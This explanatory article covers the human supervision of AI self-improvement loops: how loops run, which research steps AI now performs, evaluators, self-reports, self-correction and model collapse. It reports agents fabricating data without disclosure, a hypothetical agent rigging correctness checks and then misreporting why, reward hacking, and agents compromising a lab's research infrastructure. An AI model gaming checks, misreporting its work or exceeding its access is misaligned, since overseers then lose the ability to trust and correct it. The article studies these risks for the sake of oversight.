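# Human supervision of self-improving machine learning: the limits of model introspection and the checks needed before people step back

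## What a self-improvement loop is and what supervising it means

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system helps to improve itself, its tools or its successor. Parts of such loops are already routine engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging as of May 2026, while its staff still chose the goals. Supervising a loop means finding out what it changes, judging whether each change is an improvement, and keeping the power to refuse it. This gets harder as loops speed up and as the changes move from short programs, which a person can read, to the inside of a trained model, which nobody can yet fully read.

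The idea of a self-improvement loop is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), Good imagined a machine that outdoes any person at every kind of intellectual work. Since that work includes designing machines, this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

### Models, agents and harnesses

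A language model is a neural network made of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before into one number and passes it on. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

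The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, it mostly predicts how a passage continues, and after a poor prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting skills are stored in the weights rather than written down as rules, so a company can build a model and still be unable to explain how it arrives at a given answer.

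Post-training turns this base model into something people can use, such as an assistant or a programmer. Part of it is further imitation, on smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more frequent. The reward can come from human preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Either way, training strengthens whatever earned the reward, whether or not the developer intended it. This includes what a model says about itself, so post-training can make a model say "I checked this twice" more often without making the claim true more often.

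Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model generates this text word by word, just as it generates the answer, so the text is not a direct record of the activations.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" only for a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly reading the state of its surroundings, taking an action such as running a program, and reading the result, until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in this sense. The harness is everything around the model that makes this cycle possible, including its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Because the harness is text and code, both people and the agent can inspect and edit it. A self-improvement loop may therefore change the model's weights,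 the harness, or the code and methods that will produce the next model.

### One turn of the loop

Anthropic runs a small version of such a loop each time it releases a model. It gives the model some code that trains a small AI model. The task is to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Suppose the starting script takes 300 seconds (the timings here are invented). One turn might go as follows.

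1. Propose. The agent reads the script, finds that the processor sits idle while each batch of data loads, and rewrites the code so that the next batch loads during the current computation.
2. Run. The harness runs the new script, normally with a time limit, so that one broken candidate cannot use up the computing budget.
3. Score. The evaluator, which is whatever scores a candidate change, returns its result. Here it consists of a timer and the correctness checks: 240 seconds, all checks passed.
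4. Select. The candidate beats 300 seconds and passes, so it wins. If the agent had gained its speed by skipping a fifth of the training, the checks ought to have failed the script and the harness would have restored the old one.
5. Apply. The new script replaces the old one, and 240 seconds becomes the time to beat.
6. Repeat. The agent proposes its next change with the results so far in view.

Before every experiment, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must log the motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the budget. It must also reread the log at the start of each session. The log mixes two kinds of evidence, measured results from training runs and the agent's own account of why it ran each experiment.

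The best-known public example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released while working independently. It gives an agent a single file to edit and exactly five minutes of training per experiment, after which the agent keeps or discards the change. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

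Anthropic reports more dramatic results, which need more careful interpretation. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the test code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same test.

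Neither example is self-improvement in the full sense. As Kahn points out, Karpathy's agent tuned a separate, much smaller model rather than itself. Full self-improvement requires the faster code to help train the agent's own successor. Recursive self-improvement also requires that successor to be better at finding the next improvement. Cutting a script's running time from 300 seconds to 240 saves the same minute on every run, so the speedup alone does not compound.

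*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this mathematically. It treats the whole research operation, including any human researchers, as one unit. Three quantities govern the feedback: how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, how long that takes, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In this model, the feedback loop can be tightly closed even if the operation employs many people, provided they evaluate and integrate the machine's contributions efficiently. Human review matters because it can become a bottleneck as the volume of work grows.

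### Where people stand

People can be part of a loop, and Chen and colleagues sort loops by who validates an improvement. The code-speed example fits all three of their arrangements.

With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change before it takes effect. An engineer reads the new data-loading code, and the old script stays in place until she approves the change. With a human on the loop, the timer and the checks determine overnight which changes are kept. The engineer reads the log in the morning, tests the final script, and decides whether the company will use it to train a real model. In a closed loop, nobody makes that decision either. The system writes the change, scores it, puts it into the code that trains the next model, and continues.

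Nearly all the work in the survey has a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders see only what the leading laboratories choose to publish, so the survey may be missing the most advanced loops.

A commercial case illustrates the middle arrangement better than an overnight experiment does. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at the delivery company Meituan that learns from its own failed conversations. Over five rounds of retraining, the rate of bad cases found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Much of the cycle is automatic, but a new version has to score at least as well as the current one, hold up in a live comparison, and then get a person's approval. A separate, more powerful AI model also identifies the failures and creates the corrections. *CARE* therefore claims self-improvement only in the sense that the training experience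 and the teacher are the model's own.

Whether a system counts as "closed-loop" or "autonomous" depends on where one draws its boundary. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) presents a "closed-loop" system that improved three public training recipes. Its agents edited code, launched runs and responded to crashes without human intervention, but they worked within set tasks and budgets. Chen and colleagues describe a more ambitious project, A-Evolve-Training, which ran the entire post-training of a mid-sized model through four rounds over several weeks with nobody in the loop. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, but people had still specified its objective and the space of changes it could search. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, recommends that any claim of autonomous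 self-improvement specify how much human involvement remains and where.

### Who sets the standard

Self-improvement loops differ in how "better" is defined, as well as in how many people watch them. Chen and colleagues call self-improvement bounded when a fixed outside evaluator judges it, and open-ended when the system can also change the criteria or the improvement process itself, with no fixed outside reference. Karpathy's setup is bounded because the scoring code is in a separate file that the agent is instructed not to modify.

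Suppose the agent could edit that file as well. It might loosen a correctness check, or measure memory use instead of speed because memory was easier to save. The log would record a gain at every turn, but after enough turns the gains might have nothing to do with what Karpathy wanted. Some edits would be useful, because checks contain mistakes and a research programme that could never revise its measures would eventually get stuck. But somebody has to judge the revisions, and in a fully open-ended loop only the system being revised is left to do that.

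Running a loop unattended does not by itself produce this situation. Karpathy's agent runs all night without supervision, but the measure he chose stays the same. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the worrying kind of closure arises when training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. The paper also argues that a loop can avoid this while using almost no human-written material.

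The standard can also change. Meituan revises its customer-service rules whenever it likes, and the operators of CARE then rebuild the test from the current rules and freeze it before a candidate takes it. The loop remains bounded because the company, not the model, changes the standard. Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety stakes in a closed loop that also rewrites its own evaluator, which lacks both safeguards, and they find very few published systems of that kind.

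### Asking the system

Good's forecast depended on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then learn from the machine itself how to supervise it.

A present-day supervisor faces a smaller version of the same temptation. Reading Karpathy's 700 experiments at ten minutes each would take about 117 hours. Reading only the 20 useful ones would take a little over three, but the supervisor would then be trusting the evaluator to have picked the right 20. If the change is to a model's weights, there are no lines of code to read. It is much quicker to ask the agent what it did, why it worked, and whether it did anything the checks would miss, and the agent will answer immediately and fluently.

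Its answer is a self-report, which means anything a model says about its own states, reasons, knowledge or behaviour, whether true or not. A useful self-report must be accurate, meaning it matches the facts, and honest, meaning it passes on the relevant information the system has. These conditions can fail separately. Suppose the agent writes that the script got faster because data now loads in the background, but the gain came from a different edit in the same batch. If nothing inside the model registers the true cause, the report is wrong but not dishonest. Researchers call this confabulation, a plausible report that does not rest on the state it claims to describe. Now suppose the agent altered the script to recognise the correctness checks and return the expected numbers. If the model carries that information internally and the agent still gives the data-loading explanation, the report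 is dishonest, though the supervisor reads the same sentence as in the first case.

A model that lacks information about itself also needs a different remedy from one that conceals it. Removing every incentive to conceal does not supply the missing information. If a model is given better information about itself, that will not on its own make it disclose what it has, and could make its concealment more effective.

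Some evidence shows that what research agents report can differ from what they do. Chen and colleagues discuss SciIntegrity-Bench, which tests models in situations where the only correct response is to admit failure. Seven leading models failed it 34.2% of the time overall. When the data for a task was missing, all seven made up synthetic data and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to complete the task sharply reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the models kept fabricating data, so the pressure affected their reports much more than their conduct.

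Other cases are harder to classify. In simulated physics problems, which Chen and colleagues also discuss, agents reached the right answer while defending a wrong explanation of it, and some made general claims that their own data contradicted. This looks like plain error, but the agents had the contradicting data, and their outward behaviour alone does not show whether they failed to use it or misreported it.

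A report can also be accurate and honest without giving the supervisor any new information. If someone asks an agent which file it edited, the agent can check its log, and so can the person asking. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate and the state it describes caused it internally. Introspection could help supervisors by providing privileged access, meaning information about the model that an outsider could not get from its inputs and outputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models have any such access.

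If an action leaves a trace outside the model, a supervisor can check it without relying on the model's report. For example, CARE checks the state of its simulated business system to determine whether a refund went through, regardless of what the model wrote to the customer. No such record shows why a model preferred one edit to another, or what it would do if nobody were checking.

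## The steps of AI development and which of them still need people

Making a new model takes seven steps: choosing a problem, proposing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result, training the successor and releasing it. AI systems now do most of the coding and a growing share of the experimental work. People still choose most of the problems, decide which results to believe, and control what a company trains at full scale and what it sells. A closed loop would need machines to do all seven steps, including those where nobody has a good test of success.

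Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that public information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. Benchmarks are the usual alternative, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research work AI has taken over. There are few outside checks on the figures Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves.

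### Writing code and running it

AI has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic says it can trace more than 80% of the lines added to its production code to Claude. Some of the rest is also machine-generated, so people typed less than a fifth. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

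Engineers' work has shifted towards describing what they want and reviewing the results, and the description can be brief. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks like this one reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model grades these tasks, and it may share the blind spots of the model it is grading.

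Agents also run much of what they write. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company itself used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

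The length of the tasks overstates how independently the agents work. When OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of them. To do these two steps without people, agents would have to finish such work without help and recognise when they had failed. They would also need standing permission to use computing time, which depends on the company and not on the model's ability.

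### Proposing an experiment

On the code-speed test, where Claude reached a speedup of about 52x, Anthropic sets both the goal and the measure, and the agent only has to find faster code. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents had more to decide. They received an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and then designed every experiment themselves, shared findings and tried again.

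The score in this project is the share of the gap recovered between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the two performance levels were 60 and 80 points, for example, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

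That is a large difference, but the agents used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, while two people working for a week have perhaps 80 hours between them. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were very good at raising a score defined by others, on the systems where they could measure it, but it is much less clear whether they had found a generally useful method of supervision.

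Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed different Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

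The choice of moments favours the models, because the human is known to have done badly at each one. As a check on the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If we assume every comparison has a winner and call the share of all research decisions that are detours *s*, we can roughly combine the two results. The model wins a fraction 0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) of the time, which exceeds one half only when *s* is above 0.68. A researcher would therefore have to go astray in more than two thirds of her decisions before handing all of them to the model would be better.

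The model can still be useful as a second opinion, particularly when a researcher already suspects she is stuck. Automating the step fully is harder, because the model would need to distinguish being stuck from making progress without knowing how the session ends, and leave a good direction alone.

### Choosing the problem

OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produce by type of work, using a list of tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI had found the tasks in O*NET, a widely used database of occupations, too broad to track the automation of AI research. Its own list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This measure probably understates planning, since abandoning a project takes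 one sentence while coding it takes thousands of lines. The result fits OpenAI's own description, in which people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Chen and colleagues divide the difficulty into two parts. One is checking. If a reliable test could score research directions using few resources, a machine could search through them as it now searches through programs. The other is deciding what is worth testing. Somebody has to do this before any test is run, and a better test does not help with it.

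How much this matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic thinks that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, people could keep doing all of it and still move several times faster, with each researcher steering far more experiments. Anthropic also suggests that models may lack research taste only for a while, as they once lacked the ability to explain jokes. The first argument is stronger because it doesn't require the models' judgement to improve. The main measurement offered for the second is the rise from 51% to 64%, which was measured on moments chosen because the human had gone wrong.

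### Judging the result

Some of the judging is already automatic. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. That is a real contribution, because very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the automatic reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

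Research results are harder to judge than bugs, because a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Chen and colleagues find that training a model on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Automated researchers also produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

The agents in the weak-supervisor project worked to raise a score, but a high score did not establish whether their finding was worthwhile. An expert who reads all of a piece of research can at least consider that question. To complete this step without people, a system would need an evaluator to replace that expert, and what would make such an evaluator trustworthy is a separate question.

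### Training the successor and releasing it

A full training run combines many separate improvements. OpenAI describes researchers designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the infrastructure, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then merging the ideas that worked into a core run, where a failure at any point can hold up everything else. AI contributes to many of these tasks. In the A-Evolve-Training project, AI ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized model unattended, on an objective that people had set. For frontier models, however, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish cites an outside assessment as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). To do this step without people, a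 system would have to decide which improvements go into the run, allocate the chips, notice when something is going wrong, and stop the run.

Release needs the least technical skill of the seven steps. A script could publish any model that passed a list of tests. Companies still have people make the decision because of its consequences, and they sometimes use that control. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

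When people restrict work on one model, researchers can move most of its computing power to others. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop.

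### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a single figure for the whole process, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates kinds of research work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It rated none of the measured work at AL5.

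The index could reach 100% at AL4 with people still choosing every problem, so this result does not mean that AI development is a quarter of the way to a closed loop. Work at AL4 still begins with a person's prompt and proceeds under a person's supervision. At AL5 the system would find the problem itself, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic derived the ratings from its own Slack messages and internal documents, which outsiders cannot inspect, although Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

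In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the problems and can intervene often, as OpenAI reports they do. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes this system too as working under human supervision, so meeting the target would not by itself mean that AI development could proceed without people.

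### What self-editing systems can edit

Some published systems run several rounds of self-improvement without human intervention. How much they can improve depends on which parts of themselves they can modify.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each made up of a language model and the harness around it. At each turn it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent examines its failures on programming tasks and edits its own harness, perhaps by adding a better tool for viewing files. The edited copy then attempts the tasks. Copies that still work can join the archive even if they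 are not the best so far, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the output. Language models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each new program. It stores the better ones in a database and draws on them as examples for the next round of proposals. Chen and colleagues count AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. It can find a faster routine for training language models, but it benefits only if engineers adopt the routine and later give it a model trained that way.

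A more recent system works on text instead of code. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adapts to a new field, such as law, by revising its instructions, skills and memory of past attempts. The agent tries a set of training tasks, diagnoses its failures and edits this text. It then repeats the affected tasks and a sample of those it had already passed, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. Without help from a stronger model, the share of held-out legal tasks that the agent completed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one underlying model and from 35% to 46% with another.

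| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness: tools, prompts, workflow | The language model's weights, the test tasks, the rules for keeping and choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program that a person supplies | Its language models, the scoring function, its own search procedure |
| Recursa | Its instructions, skills and memory | The language model's weights, the harness, the training tasks |

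The Darwin Gödel Machine and Recursa are partly recursive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better coding agent may also be better at editing its own code. Recursa stores reflections on how past learning went and uses them in later rounds. But none of the three systems trains the language model it runs on. Once improvements to the harness or the notes have made full use of that model's abilities, further improvement requires a new model, which people supply.

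### Closed loops and self-sustaining loops

A loop is self-sustaining if each cycle's improvement makes the next one at least as large, in percentage terms, without an ever-growing supply of outside help such as more chips or more staff. A loop may meet this condition with people still in it, and closing the loop by taking them out does not ensure that its gains will continue.

Suppose the first cycle makes a system 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before. The total is

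1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

which levels off near 1.21. Running the cycles faster brings the system to that ceiling sooner and does not raise it. If every cycle gives 10% instead, ten cycles give 1.10¹⁰, or 2.59 times the starting level, and the growth continues. If each gain is a tenth larger than the last (10%, then 11%, then 12.1%), ten cycles give about 4.36. In the first few turns the three loops look alike. After two cycles they stand at 1.16, 1.21 and 1.22, and ordinary measurement error could hide much of the difference.

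A laboratory can have a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement even if people approve every release, as long as each model speeds up the staff's work on the next one enough. The best outside evidence on whether this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29. The blogger thezvi reproduces the assessment's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

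METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the share at around 80%, with much uncertainty. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. On this evidence, AI is already speeding up AI development substantially, even though the process still needs people.

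Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

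Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original time. The unchanged part might be waiting for experiments to finish, or human review, which Anthropic already names as a bottleneck.

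There are also reasons to doubt the estimate of 2. Infobae reports that the benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make growth in any later period look faster by comparison. Readers cannot settle this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that explaining the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about data that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

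One doubling also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. AI may have given Anthropic a single large boost by taking over coding, in which case the pace would settle at its new level until AI took over another step. Or each generation of models may be raising the pace again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But it says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it is not confident in this part. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require measuring the pace over several more generations of models and accounting separately for the growth in computing power.

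## How a loop tells an improvement from a mere change

A model can rewrite a program, a prompt or a set of training examples thousands of times a day, and many of the rewrites will be no better than the originals. The evaluator selects which ones to keep. If it consistently errs in the same direction, the loop will accumulate those errors as efficiently as real gains. A timer and some correctness checks were enough to judge a faster training script, but most of what people want from an AI system is harder to measure.

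### From proof checkers to a model's own judgement

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, running the work and testing it, learned judges, and a model's unaided judgement of itself. In the papers they surveyed, the loops with the strongest demonstrated gains used signals near the top of this ranking. They present this as a pattern they noticed, not as a measured law.

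A proof checker takes a statement and a candidate proof, both in a formal language, and either accepts or rejects the proof. Confident wording doesn't affect the result, so a loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof. But the statement may not capture what people want. If an engineer wants a program that sorts a list but formally requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Outside mathematics and some parts of software, people can rarely express what they want in formal terms.

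Testing applies much more widely. Running a program against tests produces passes, failures, error messages and timings. A failed test is good evidence of a fault, but a passed test shows only that the program works on that case. This allows reward hacking, or scoring well with an evaluator without doing what it was meant to measure. A pass is weaker evidence still if the model also writes the tests, because they tend to fit the faulty code it wrote alongside them, according to the work on a system called CoSPlay. Even sound tests do not guarantee stable training. Jianzhe Lin, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, trained models to write code using a checkable pass-or-fail reward. The models' success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

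An essay or a piece of advice can't be tested by running it, as code can. Instead, a learned judge scores the work or picks the better of two answers, often using a list of criteria. Some judges are reward models, networks trained to predict people's preferences, and others are general language models instructed to grade. Zheng and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues treat as a foundation of the field, found that language-model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but were influenced by the order and length of the answers and favoured their own output.

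Training a system to score well with a judge makes the judge's flaws matter more. Leo Gao and colleagues found that as a system gets better at scoring well on a reward model, its true quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the score keeps going up. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also points to evidence that the scores a loop uses to accept changes can increase while correctness, measured from outside the loop, declines. A supervisor who sees only the score can't tell whether quality is rising or falling.

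A model can also grade its own answer by its stated confidence, the probability it assigned to its own words, or how often it reaches the same answer over repeated attempts. This takes very little compute and works on any question, but it fails whenever the model is confidently wrong. In DeVilling's *Mirror Loop* experiment, which Chen and colleagues also discuss, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make it rise again.

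### Models correcting their own reasoning

The best-known evidence on how well models judge their own answers unaided comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, and then answered again. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems at its first attempt, 183 after one review, and 178 after two.

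The researchers also ran a version that used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. GPT-4 then repaired four of its nine mistakes, reaching 195 correct answers. Without the key, it could not reliably tell which answers needed repair, and it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in these questions often sound plausible, and a request to look for problems may push a model towards a different option.

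The wording of the request affects the result. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its mathematics answers and explain, its score fell by only one question in 200, but none of the wordings they tried raised the score. Having copies of a model debate did not solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

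These models are long out of date, so their exact figures should not be applied to current ones. Later work, which Chen and colleagues review, has narrowed the finding. Stav and colleagues found that unaided revision keeps some value when the task has explicit constraints that the model can check. A word limit would be an example, since counting the words is in effect a small test. Shaomu Tan and colleagues had nine models revise literary translations and found that the revisions improved style and fluency, but improved faithfulness less consistently. Jiao and colleagues trained a model to solve problems and to refine its solutions, rewarding both according to whether the final answer was right. The model learned revision as a skill, but it did so from an outside check on its answers.

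### When the same model answers and judges

A bad self-correction spoils one answer, but self-rewarding training builds the model's judgement into its weights, where it affects every later answer. In this method, which Yuan and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, the model produces several answers to each question and sets the reward for each one itself. The updated model then does both the answering and the judging in the next round. The method is attractive because a better model may also be a better judge.

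Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can raise its accuracy, but only up to a limit, as an invented example shows. On 80 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 20, a misconception leads it to give the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. If training with this reward succeeds completely, the model gives its most common answer every time. It then gets the 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, so its accuracy rises to 80%.

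That is a real gain, and it needed no answer key. But the model is now wrong on the other 20 questions every time, and further rounds can't help because its answers agree perfectly with its own judgement, giving the loop a score of 100% by its own measure. The model also no longer wavers on those 20 questions, which used to be a sign that something might be wrong. Chuyi Tan and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, identified this mechanism in real self-rewarding systems, where rewards tied to confidence give too much credit to the model's most confident mistakes.

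Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, tested 26 models on predicting sequences of digits and examined how each model's predictions departed from anything that a fixed set of simple programs could explain. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. The researchers chose this comparison after an earlier one had found nothing, and their method may produce some of the similarity, so the result is only weak evidence that judges from the same family make similar mistakes.

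Meituan's customer-service model also acts as its own teacher, but its training does not rely on the model's assessment of its own work. Jiang and colleagues give the teacher, but not the student, a reviewed diagnosis of the failed conversation and a verified repair.

### How rare cases disappear

Loops that train on their own output can also fail even when no judge is involved. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate, which is called model collapse.

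A small calculation shows how the rare parts disappear. Suppose a company has 100 customer messages. Ninety are ordinary requests, and each of the other ten is a different rare kind, such as a refund request for a customer who has died. A model learns these proportions exactly and generates 100 new messages. The next model learns only from those and generates 100 more, and so on.

Each rare kind makes up 1% of the first set, so its chance of not appearing in the next 100 messages is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once a kind is missing, no later model in this chain can produce it. On average, about six of the ten kinds remain after one generation, between four and five after two, and fewer than two after ten.

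A summary measure would barely register this loss. Ordinary requests still make up 90% of the messages on average, because the rare kinds that survive by luck become more common. The paper by Zenil and colleagues measures diversity as the chance that two random messages are of different kinds, and proves that with *N* messages per generation, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* each generation. Here it would fall by about a tenth over ten generations, from 0.189 to about 0.171, while more than four fifths of the rare kinds vanished.

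Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 messages, the measure shrinks by only 0.01% per generation. Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly, so the calculation isolates one cause of collapse and does not predict how fast a particular model will degrade.

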